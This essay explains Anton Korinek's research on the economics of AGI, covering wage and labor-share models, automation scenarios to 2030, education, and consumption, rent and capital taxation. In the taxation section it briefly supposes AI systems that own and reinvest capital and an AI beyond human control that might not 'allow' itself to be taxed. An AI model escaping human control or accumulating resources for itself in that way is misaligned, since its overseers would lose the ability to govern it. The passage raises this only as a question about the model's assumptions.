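# Anton Korinek's agenda for economic policy in the age of AGI

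## The 2024 paper and its model of an economy with AGI

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, studies what happens to wages, growth and public finances if machines become able to do the work that people do now. In September 2024 he released a working paper on the policy side of that question, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), and much of what he has published since takes up parts of it. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. He also assumes that robots able to do any physical work will follow soon after. Machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, including physical work, are called transformative AI.

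Korinek wrote the paper for a 2024 conference held by the International Monetary Fund and the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued it as Working Paper 32980. MIT Press published the conference volume as *Steering Structural Change* in 2026, and in June 2026 Korinek still listed his paper as a chapter forthcoming from that press. Separately, he held fellowships at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, between 2021 and 2025, and Brookings later published a primer on taxation that he wrote with the economist Lee Lockwood.

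### From financial crises to AI

Korinek took his doctorate at Columbia University in 2007 under the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, with a dissertation on dollar borrowing in emerging markets. Korinek's curriculum vitae (2025) shows a decade of papers on financial crises and the regulation of international capital flows. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that he decided to move to the economics of AI in 2015, when AI was improving quickly and he had just become a father. He warned his future colleagues at Virginia about the switch before he joined them in 2018.

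From 2021 to 2024 he led economics work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. Since 2025 he has directed, now jointly, the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at Virginia. He and Stiglitz have continued to write together, including about "steering", the use of policy to influence which technologies firms develop, for example ones that raise the demand for workers. With Agrawal and Brynjolfsson, he also edited *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), an NBER volume of sixteen studies from a conference at Stanford in September 2025.

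He is now on leave from the university. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hired him to lead research on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. His team belongs to the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company. This gives Korinek an interest in his own subject, because Anthropic stands to gain or lose from how governments tax and regulate AI companies, and a business that sells AI also benefits when economists expect AI to transform the economy. Korinek (2026) addressed this with a disclaimer at the start of *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, saying that the views were his own, rested on research at the University of Virginia and did not necessarily represent those of Anthropic or its institute.

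Two sources inside the University of Virginia funded the 2024 paper, and Korinek did not join Anthropic's outside council of economic advisers until 2025. The conflict of interest therefore matters more for his recent work than for the 2024 paper, which set the agenda.

### The eight challenges

Korinek begins with the evidence that AGI might be close. Compute, the computing power that goes into training and running AI systems, had doubled every six months for the most advanced models, and better algorithms were getting about 2.5 times as much out of it each year. Together he puts the gain at roughly tenfold a year. He then describes how an economy with AGI would work, and from that description he draws eight challenges for policy:

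1. **Inequality and income distribution.** The gains would go mainly to the owners of capital and AI systems, while social insurance still depends on having a job.
2. **Education and skills.** Many of the skills that people now spend years acquiring would lose their market value.
3. **Social and political stability.** Widespread loss of work and income could cause unrest and weaken democratic institutions.
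4. **Macroeconomic policy.** Unemployment would tell central banks less about inflation, and governments would need revenue from something other than labor.
5. **Antitrust and market regulation.** The cost of compute, data and talent could leave one company, or a few, in control of the market for AGI.
6. **Intellectual property.** Patents and copyright may suit an economy badly if machines can turn out inventions and creative works at great speed.
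7. **The environment.** Rapid growth in output could bring rapid growth in energy use and emissions.
8. **Global AI governance.** Countries would have to spread the benefits and pay for AI safety, a public good: everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so too little of it is on offer.

The environmental challenge is mostly a consequence of the growth that Korinek expects. If output takes off, energy use will probably grow far faster than the single-digit annual rates that forecasters currently project for advanced countries. Each additional tonne of pollution does more damage than the one before, so a huge increase in dirty energy would do disproportionate harm unless producers had to pay for it. Korinek notes that AGI might also help develop nuclear fusion, cleaner products and better climate models, but he does not estimate the size of the harm or the benefits.

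Korinek does not rank the eight challenges. He writes that preparing for AGI means meeting all of them "and likely many more", which gives a finance ministry little help in deciding where to start.

He also takes AGI as given. This is a choice for the sake of clarity, and he makes it openly: he cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess of 5 to 20 years, notes how uncertain Hinton was, and proceeds as if the guess were right. The Stanford conference worked in the same way. Its organisers asked the participants to "suspend disbelief" and to assume that the technology exists, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in the volume's introduction. The method is reasonable for contingency planning, though it can produce no evidence about whether or when the contingency will arrive. (In September 2026 Korinek told Cole that in the big macroeconomic picture "you can't really see AI anywhere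 yet".)

Korinek adds that the challenges are "directionally correct" even if full AGI does not come soon. That is easier to accept for some of them than for others. A handful of companies could dominate the AI market without anything like AGI, but in his model, wages would stop being most people's main source of income only with something very close to it.

### Three production functions

A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from its inputs. Korinek uses three, one for each age of economic history. In all of them, Y is output, A is the level of technology, and F is a rule for combining the inputs. He uses each one to find the marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more unit of work, because this sets the wage in a competitive market. The marginal product depends on which inputs are reproducible, meaning that people can keep making more of them.

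For the Malthusian age, before the Industrial Revolution, the function is

Y = A F(T, L)

where T is land and L is labor. Technology barely moved and the amount of land was fixed. Labor was the reproducible input, in the literal sense that people had children. More hands on the same fields meant that each additional pair added less, and the population grew until the marginal product of labor was down at subsistence. Land was the scarce input and the valuable one. The marginal human, Korinek writes, was "dispensable" from a purely economic point of view.

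In the industrial age the function becomes

Y = A F(K, L)

K is capital, the produced means of production, such as buildings, machines and computers. The word also covers the wealth held in them. Capital can be reproduced and technology keeps improving, but the number of workers grows slowly. Labor is now the bottleneck, so its marginal product rises as capital and technology grow. Output in the advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and wages have risen in parallel.

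With AGI, Korinek writes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M stands for machines in a special sense: AI compute and robots that can do whatever a worker does. Nearly everything in the argument comes from the plus sign. It makes a unit of M a perfect substitute for a unit of L, so an employer will pay no more for the person than for the machine. And since people (or machines) can build more of both K and M, no fixed input is left in the formula to hold back growth. Double K and double L + M, and output doubles, whereas doubling capital alone in an industrial economy gives much less than that. Korinek expects A to grow faster too, because AI would be doing research.

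Korinek acknowledges that this model is simple. He notes that a fuller one would split labor into cognitive and physical work, with AI replacing the first and robots the second. If robots arrive later than AI, physical labor would stay scarce for a time, and the people who do it might fare much better than office workers. The formula also does not cover the transition from today's economy to one with AGI, so Korinek uses four scenarios from a task-based model. That model treats work as many separate tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

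### A worked example

Korinek does not put numbers into the three functions. A standard textbook form is enough to see what the last of them implies:

F = K^0.4 (L + M)^0.6

If A is 1 and the economy starts with 100 units of capital, 100 units of labor and no machines, output is 100. The wage is 0.60 per unit of labor, so workers earn 60 in total. The labor share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers, is therefore 60 percent, which is about its level in the United States today.

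Now add 300 machines and change nothing else.

| | No machines, capital 100 | 300 machines, capital 100 | 300 machines, capital 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 230 | 400 |
| Wage per unit of labor | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Workers' total income | 60 | 34 | 60 |
| Labor share | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Return per unit of capital | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Output rises to about 230. But 400 units of labor and machines now share the capital that 100 units of labor used before, so one more worker adds less output. The wage, 0.6 × (K / (L + M))^0.4, falls to about 0.34. Workers receive about 34 of the 230, the owners of the machines about 103, and the owners of the other capital about 92.

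Workers have lost about 26, but output has grown by about 130, and Korinek sees "the contours of a solution" in this growth. Transferring a fifth of the extra output to workers would make up their loss and still leave everyone else better off. Economists call such a change, in which some people gain and nobody loses, a Pareto improvement. Korinek calls the share needed a "small sliver" of the rising output. A fifth is larger than that suggests, but the fraction shrinks as machines multiply, to about 12 percent with 900 of them.

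This arithmetic assumes the transfer has no cost, but real taxes discourage some of the activity they fall on. It also leaves out politics. The people who would pay for the transfer may not agree to it, even if it could leave everyone better off. Korinek concedes that the solution "may face significant political economy challenges". In *The Political Economy of Policies for Structural Change*, a chapter of the same conference volume, Frieden (2026) expects that government attempts to speed, alter or impede such a transformation will cause plenty of conflict.

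The last column of the table shows wages recovering as capital grows. In the middle column, a unit of capital earns 0.92, up from 0.40. Suppose 0.40 was the normal return, just enough to make someone invest. The other 0.52 is then economic rent, income beyond what is needed to make an activity happen, and it gives investors a strong reason to add capital. If they do so until capital has also reached 400, each worker and each machine has as much capital to work with as each worker had at the start. Output is then 400, and the wage is back at 0.60.

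The labor share still stays at 15 percent. In this economy it equals 0.6 × L / (L + M), which does not depend on capital or technology, so a low labor share follows directly once machines are perfect substitutes for labor and there are many of them. The wage falls only if machines grow faster than the capital that complements them and technology does not make up the difference. (In the middle column, a 74 percent improvement in A would have restored the old wage without any new capital.) Korinek's claim that wages will diminish as machines accumulate is therefore stronger than his formula can support, especially since he expects capital to accumulate and technology to accelerate at the same time.

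Wages could fall, as Korinek argues, if machines become cheaper. Investors will put their money into whichever of K and M earns the higher return, until the two returns are equal. If a unit of each costs the same and wears out equally fast, the wage in the example settles at about 0.51. If the price of machines then halves, investors shift towards them and the wage settles at about 0.39. Korinek expects steep price falls. An Nvidia GB200 chip cost around $60,000 when he was writing, and he was "certain" that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Whether wages fall thus depends on whether cheaper machines lower them more than better technology raises them, and the production function alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

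The gap between labor's share and labor's income also appears in his later work, with more realistic numbers. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, modelled the American economy up to 2030. In their most extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, but output is about a third higher than it would have been without AI. Total labor income therefore hardly changes, since 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, singled out this result as the central point for the debate on redistribution. He is right about total income, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the same scenario.

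Land no longer appears in the AGI function, although Korinek brings it back a few pages later. He argues that AGI will not end scarcity, contrary to a popular view in Silicon Valley. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and he expects land, energy and raw materials to remain in limited supply while chips and robots become plentiful. Computers, robots and human labor could then become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food, which is one possibility he describes. In that case the 0.60 in the last column of the table overstates how well workers are doing, because it measures the wage in units of total output. A household that spends most of its income on rent, heating and groceries could be worse off at the same wage.

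## What could happen to wages, jobs and education

Korinek's four scenarios for the transition to AGI come from a task-based model he built with Donghyun Suh, also of the University of Virginia. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) split all work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching a class, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading the students' faces. They rank the tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes hardly any, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a great deal, even though people find it easy.

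In the model, machines can do every task below a certain threshold of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has. Production requires all the tasks, and they complement each other, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. The simulations use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so if one task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to the rest, firms use only about 5 percent less of it.

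### When automation lowers wages

Automation pushes wages up by putting plentiful capital to work on more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The figures below are calculated with Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values, with capital fixed at its starting level of 4.6 units per worker.

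| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 99% |
| 40% | 1.27 | 1.15 | 91% |
| 60% | 2.10 | 1.41 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

In the simulation, the wage peaks at about 58 percent automation, and the economy starts just past that point, at 61 percent. At 82 percent, so few human-only tasks remain that some workers have to compete with machines for tasks that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, little more than a third of the starting wage.

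But capital's higher return attracts investment, and the added capital makes labor scarcer again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With their parameters, and provided that some tasks always remain that only humans can do, the effect on wages depends on how fast the set of those tasks shrinks. If it shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep up with automation and wages collapse.

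### The four scenarios

In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no upper limit, and the set of tasks only humans can do shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows about 2 percent a year, and wages grow at roughly the same rate.

The two AGI scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity. If machines reach it in 20 years, wages rise slightly at first but collapse before the last task is automated, while growth settles at 18 percent a year. If machines reach it in 5 years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they begin to rise again around year 9, once enough capital has accumulated.

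The 18 percent growth figure is calculated from assumed parameters and is not a forecast. The formula takes a 50 percent gross return on capital, subtracts 10 percentage points for depreciation and 4 for impatience, and divides the result by 2 to account for people's reluctance to postpone consumption. With a gross return of 30 percent, the same formula gives 8 percent growth.

The other results depend on whether there is a ceiling on the complexity of tasks people can do. Korinek and Suh expect one because the human brain has finite computing capacity, so no task that people can do is infinitely complex. That seems right, but they also note that society may refuse to automate some tasks that machines could do. In the model, such a refusal has the same effect as a task being too hard for machines, so whether wages collapse is partly a matter of choice. But if a government slowed automation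 to maximise wage growth in the 20-year scenario, the economy would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If a fixed resource such as minerals earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after 25 years. If AI also automates research, technology improves faster and raises wages again, even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh did not combine both effects in one model, so their work does not settle where wages would go in the long run after AGI.

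### Comparative advantage

Korinek accepts that people and machines would always gain from trading with each other, but he argues that this guarantees nothing about the terms of trade, meaning how much a person gets for an hour of work. He is responding to some people's objection that workers need not worry because of comparative advantage. They reason that even if machines are better at everything, an hour of machine time spent cooking is an hour not spent designing drugs, so it makes sense to leave some of the cooking to people.

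Suppose a machine cooks 20 meals an hour, a cook makes one, and an hour of machine time rents for $400. Each machine-made meal costs $20, so nobody will pay the cook more than $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $40, the cook can earn at most $2 an hour, even though the cook still has a comparative advantage in cooking and still gains from trade. Korinek's own example is the horse, which kept its comparative advantage but lost most of its economic value to the combustion engine.

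The dispute is about how much it will cost to use machines. If computing power stays scarce and has more valuable uses than cooking, the cook's livelihood is safe. Korinek and Suh consider a shortage of this kind, in which a breakthrough makes many tasks automatable before anyone has built the compute to do them. At first people keep doing those tasks, and compute earns very high returns. Those returns attract investment, which pushes wages down until machines have taken over the newly automatable tasks. After that, more investment raises wages again, as long as there are other tasks that only people can do. A shortage of chips therefore delays the fall in wages, perhaps for a long time. But chips can be made in ever larger amounts, and the comparative-advantage argument holds only if the shortage lasts.

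### Work that people might keep

Korinek lists eight reasons why people could still find paid work after AGI. He expects four of them to fade:

- **Time.** Firms need years to build and install the machines. Consultants and car workers would probably be replaced sooner than government employees, because they face more competition.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** Machines would have to learn some jobs by practice, such as restoring antique clocks.
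- **Distrust.** Clients may want a doctor or lawyer as a "human veneer" who passes on the AI's advice.
- **Law.** Judges, lawmakers and company officers currently have to be natural persons.

The rest depend on lasting human preferences. Parents may want a person to look after their children, even if a robot would do it better. Sports fans want to watch human players, and many believers would not accept a religious rite from a machine. Korinek's last reason is that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act according to human values and intentions, needs people because only they can finally judge what those values are.

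He doubts that even these jobs will survive in large numbers, because anyone who insists on a human will be giving up more and more quality. The model he built with Suh gives a more hopeful result if 5 percent of tasks stay human for good. With their parameters, wages would eventually settle at about 35 times the starting level, after capital per worker had grown almost 80-fold, because human work would be the only thing in short supply. But this works only if people keep wanting the human version at almost any price. If they switch to a robot therapist once the human one costs 35 times as much, the 5 percent shrinks and so do the wage gains. The strength of the preference matters more than the number of such jobs at the start.

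### Education

In Korinek's view, much of higher education pays off because it teaches scarce cognitive skills, which AGI would by definition have. Training for jobs that people want a human to do would keep its market value. Until AGI arrives, he would also teach AI literacy, which includes knowing when an AI's output needs human judgment.

Korinek thinks education would keep its civic value, since citizens need to understand what AI is doing to their society to have a say in it. He expects basic schooling to suffer less than universities, because schools also do much besides teaching skills. Employers would learn less about a future worker from a degree, though it might still confer status. Korinek also foresees conflict over the lifetime posts that universities have promised to specialists in subjects for which demand could vanish.

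Korinek cites studies in which generative AI helped inexperienced and less skilled workers more than experts, and he reads this as early evidence that skill is starting to lose value. Those studies measured how well people did their work, not whom employers would hire, and newer payroll data appear to show a rather different pattern in hiring.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues took up the narrower question of what AI could do to the American economy by 2030 without a rapid advance in robotics. In their model, AI can take over tasks only in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of workers. It can affect all other workers, from electricians to care assistants, only indirectly. Tasks complement each other as strongly as in the 2024 model.

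Displaced cognitive workers have to look for jobs in the other group. In normal times, searching outside one's own group is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it, and in the extreme scenario this falls to 4 percent. Cognitive wages also fall slowly, closing only half the gap to their market level each year, so firms lay people off.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
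| Work done with AI (share of all tasks) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
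| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Other workers gain so much in the extreme scenario because their work becomes scarce relative to everything that AI makes cheap, and is needed alongside it. The split of cognitive workers' losses between lower pay and fewer jobs is much less certain. If their wages could adjust immediately, those wages would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, but almost all of these workers would have a job.

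The average wage rises in all three cases, and the authors expect it to rise in the long run too. The mechanism is the same as in the 2024 model, although the result looks like the opposite. Once investment has brought the return on capital back to normal, workers receive all the savings from cheaper production. In the 2024 model, if there is enough capital, the wage rises with every advance in automation until the last task is automated, then drops at once to the return on capital. The 2026 model rules out that drop by assuming that more than a third of work stays beyond AI's reach, so its results are no reassurance about wages after AGI.

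Even before 2030, the rise in the average wage depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to higher returns. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental rate of capital increases its supply by 3 percent, though nobody has measured this response. They concede that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than this, but justify the assumption by the speed at which world markets finance and build computing capacity. If supply increases by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent below the no-AI path rather than above it.

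### Will AI speed up its own progress?

Automated research has little effect in the 2026 model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Research receives a nearly fixed share of GDP, so an economy that is a third larger spends about a third more on it. This raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to about 2 percent a year, a difference that takes decades to add up. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model, because the model fixes the path of AI capabilities in advance.

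*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which Korinek co-wrote, adds that missing link. In its model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the equations becomes infinite. The scenario paper cites this work and describes its own estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound.

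Output will not actually become infinite, partly because some resources are fixed, as in Korinek and Suh's extension. The two 2026 papers differ mainly in whether they assume that better AI makes the next AI come sooner. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues point out in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of their research, that Anthropic and OpenAI explicitly plan to develop their next models with their current ones. Those plans make this feedback hard to leave out of any forecast beyond a few years, though they don't settle how strong it is.

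Experts outside this group expect far less. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper from March 2026, they put growth at about 4 percent even with rapid AI progress, below the substantial scenario's rate for 2030. Companies seem to expect more. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use the amount companies are investing to infer an expected long-term growth rate of about 7 percent a year, with a wide range of possible outcomes. Neither estimate is strong evidence against the other, because companies can overinvest and economists can be slow to imagine a break with the past.

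### What payrolls show so far

The most closely watched evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms, up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

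Young workers are the exception. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay has barely reacted.

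This seems to conflict with Korinek's reading of the early studies, which is that AI devalued experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down, which is the core of formal education, and complements knowledge that people gain on the job. If they are right, a degree could lose market value well before AGI, as Korinek expects, while experience gains value for a time. The same pattern could also leave fewer experienced workers later on, because people need to be hired as beginners to gain that experience.

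It is unclear how much of the gap AI has caused, and the study does not present its estimates as causal. The gap shrinks after controlling for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Most employers had not yet adopted AI by then, so something else probably contributed too.

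The three scenarios for 2030 start from the same data and hardly diverge before the end of 2027, so weak effects in mid-2026 are consistent with all of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities improve, how fast they spread through the economy and how much productivity they add, although other economic shocks could blur the early signals.

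## Redistribution, taxation and macroeconomic policy

Most social insurance depends on work. People earn pensions over decades in a job, claim unemployment benefits when they lose one and, in many countries, get health insurance through an employer. Government revenue also depends on work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write in *The future of tax policy*, a short article for Brookings, that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labor. If AI displaces workers on a large scale, more people will need support while the main source of money for it shrinks relative to the economy.

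Korinek set out this problem in 2024 without solving it. He suggested income that does not depend on work, such as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. For revenue, he mentioned taxes on capital, including AI-related assets, and new forms of value-added tax, but he did not choose between them. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) base the choice on whether people still consume most of what the economy produces.

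### The limits of taxing labor

Suppose that they do, but that labor's role is fading. The most that a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of output, is then

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labor share. ε measures how strongly work responds to pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax that cuts take-home pay by 10 percent makes people work about 5 percent less. There is a ceiling because a higher rate takes more of each wage but leaves fewer wages to tax. The figures below assume that ε is 0.5.

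| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

All American taxes total about 25 percent of GDP. By this formula, labor taxes alone could raise that much until the labor share fell to 29 percent, when the tax rate would have to be close to 90 percent. No sensible government would tax labor at close to the revenue-maximizing rate, since the last increase would hurt workers and raise no revenue.

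However, the ceiling is a share of output, and output may be growing fast. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the ceiling in dollars is about 5 percent higher than without AI, despite the lower labor share. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor earnings might not fall, but argue that a widening gap between workers and owners would still give governments a reason to look for other revenue. Funding current public spending is therefore less of a problem than increasing it in line with the economy.

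### Why a consumption tax

Korinek and Lockwood would replace taxes on labor mainly with taxes on consumption. A permanent 25 percent tax on all consumption has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent levy on existing wealth. If wages disappear, the consumption tax still raises revenue because the part equivalent to a wealth levy remains.

A consumption tax also does not change the reward for saving. Someone who saves $100 at 5 percent interest can buy 5 percent more next year with or without the tax, because it takes the same share of both purchases. A 40 percent tax on interest would cut that reward to 3 percent. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can therefore replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax and make some people better off and nobody worse off. But they acknowledge that this fails if some people cannot borrow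 or have no savings. Those people would pay the higher prices without benefiting from the better return, and they are likely to include many of the workers the policy is meant to help.

A consumption tax would need a rate of roughly 37.5 percent on top of the pre-tax price to raise all current American revenue, without funding any new transfers, because revenue is about a quarter of GDP and consumption about two thirds. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) write in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a UBI of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, almost as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest. Adding that cost, about a sixth of GDP, without cutting other spending would bring the consumption tax to more than 60 percent.

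Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so a flat consumption tax takes proportionally more from them. An equal payment to everyone would offset this, and a government could also tax each household's income minus its savings, at rates that rise with the amount. Evasion is harder to deal with. The economic damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, and at 60 percent people would have strong reasons to buy on the black market or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by varying the rate across goods, for example by charging more on digital services, which are easy to monitor. They also accept that a tax on the normal return to capital could supplement the consumption tax if it reached its practical limit.

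### Rents, robots and compute

Rents are a better target because taxing them does not discourage anything useful. The amount of bare land, for example, stays the same however heavily a government taxes it. Korinek and Lockwood expect radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy to become more important sources of rent, along with monopoly profits.

Rents are hard to recognise. The supply of a mineral looks fixed until high prices pay for more exploration, and a company's huge profit may be the reward for a gamble that its rivals lost. A cash-flow tax could in theory separate rents from the returns that justify an investment. Firms deduct each investment in full at once, so the government in effect pays a share of the cost and later collects the same share of the proceeds. An investment that only just pays off therefore yields no net tax. For this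 to work, the government must share losses as fully as gains, which is difficult in practice.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to AI and would not yet tax the robots or computing hardware that firms use in production, because this would discourage investment that makes the economy richer. The Brookings article compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Korinek and Lockwood do see a place for taxes on AI services that consumers buy, such as robotic house cleaning, AI assistants or tokens (the small units in which AI companies measure and sell text). Businesses would be exempt, as they are from value-added tax. Otherwise a bakery would pay tax on the AI that does its accounts, and its customers would be taxed on a price that already included that tax.

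This advice suits AI companies, and Korinek was an unpaid adviser to Anthropic when the paper came out. But the principle predates the industry. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under broad conditions, governments should tax final goods and not the inputs to production, whether those are lathes or graphics chips.

### When AI systems own the capital

A consumption tax would raise little revenue if AI systems owned most capital and reinvested nearly all their earnings in data centers and power plants. The same would be true in a less exotic scenario, where a handful of people owned the AI industry, already had everything they wanted to buy, and reinvested the rest of their income.

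Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing the AI's capital as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In their model, people live entirely on what the government takes from this capital. A higher tax rate gives them a larger share of the capital each year but leaves less of it to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4 percent a year.

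The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, not just its profits, so a low rate can take a large share of the gain. In one example, the stock grows by 20 percent a year before tax. Of every 100 units, which become 120, a 4 percent tax takes 4.8, or about a quarter of the gain. If people in this example are more reluctant to let consumption start low and rise steeply, it is better to take more now, since later generations will be far richer anyway. The best rate then rises to about 11 percent, which takes almost two thirds of the gain.

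The answer therefore depends heavily on preferences that economists cannot measure well. If β is exactly 1, the simple formula gives a rate of zero, and nobody would ever consume anything.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft of their paper, doubts that taxing capital would be much of a break with the past. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever the theory recommends. He thinks they do so partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, and that this legitimacy could be worth far more than the lost investment, especially if AI made its owners enormously rich. In the published version, Korinek and Lockwood agree that corporate taxes could become the basis of a harvesting tax, but add that today's corporate taxes largely exempt the normal return, through deductions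 for depreciation and interest, and a harvesting tax would have to tax that return.

Weinzierl also asks why an AI beyond human control would "allow" anyone to tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't address this, because it assumes that the government can collect the tax. Their result is more useful for AI that still obeys people. A nonprofit running such a system for everyone's benefit could voluntarily follow the same rule, paying out a share of 1 − β each year and reinvesting the rest.

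### Paying people or paying for work

Weinzierl worries mainly about displaced workers. He suspects that a large UBI would do little to help a society in which most people no longer have jobs. He would rather use consumption tax revenue to subsidize work, including tasks that give people meaning but earn them little today.

Korinek and Lockwood reply, citing a result from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, that making transfers depend on work is worthwhile only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job. Some of those benefits, such as stronger social ties or a more stable political system, could go to others. People might also underestimate how much they need the structure a job gives their day. Without such effects, everyone is better off receiving the money either way and deciding for themselves whether to work.

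This makes the dispute empirical, but the evidence that work matters to people does not settle it. In a refugee camp experiment that Dynan and colleagues review, Hussam and colleagues found that a job improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and that two thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working temporarily without pay. People willing to work without pay clearly know what work is worth to them, so by Korinek and Juelfs's logic they need no subsidy, though they do need someone to offer them a job.

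Another study in the same review found that long-term unemployed Germans became much more satisfied with life once they retired. They still had no work, but people no longer expected them to have any, so some of the harm of joblessness might fade if joblessness became normal. For now, Americans lean towards Weinzierl's view. In a survey on how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a universal payment.

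### How much would workers need?

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok argues that the need for redistribution may be much smaller than the fall in the labor share suggests. If AI makes output G times what it would otherwise have been, and the labor share falls from 60 percent to s, keeping workers' total income at its level without AI requires a transfer of 0.60/G − s, as a share of GDP. In the extreme scenario for 2030, this transfer is almost zero.

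He also considers three ten-year scenarios. If AI displaces some workers but growth barely changes, workers need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP. If growth doubles to about 4 percent a year and people find new tasks, they need no transfer. If growth reaches 10 percent a year and the labor share drops to 23 percent, they need a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP.

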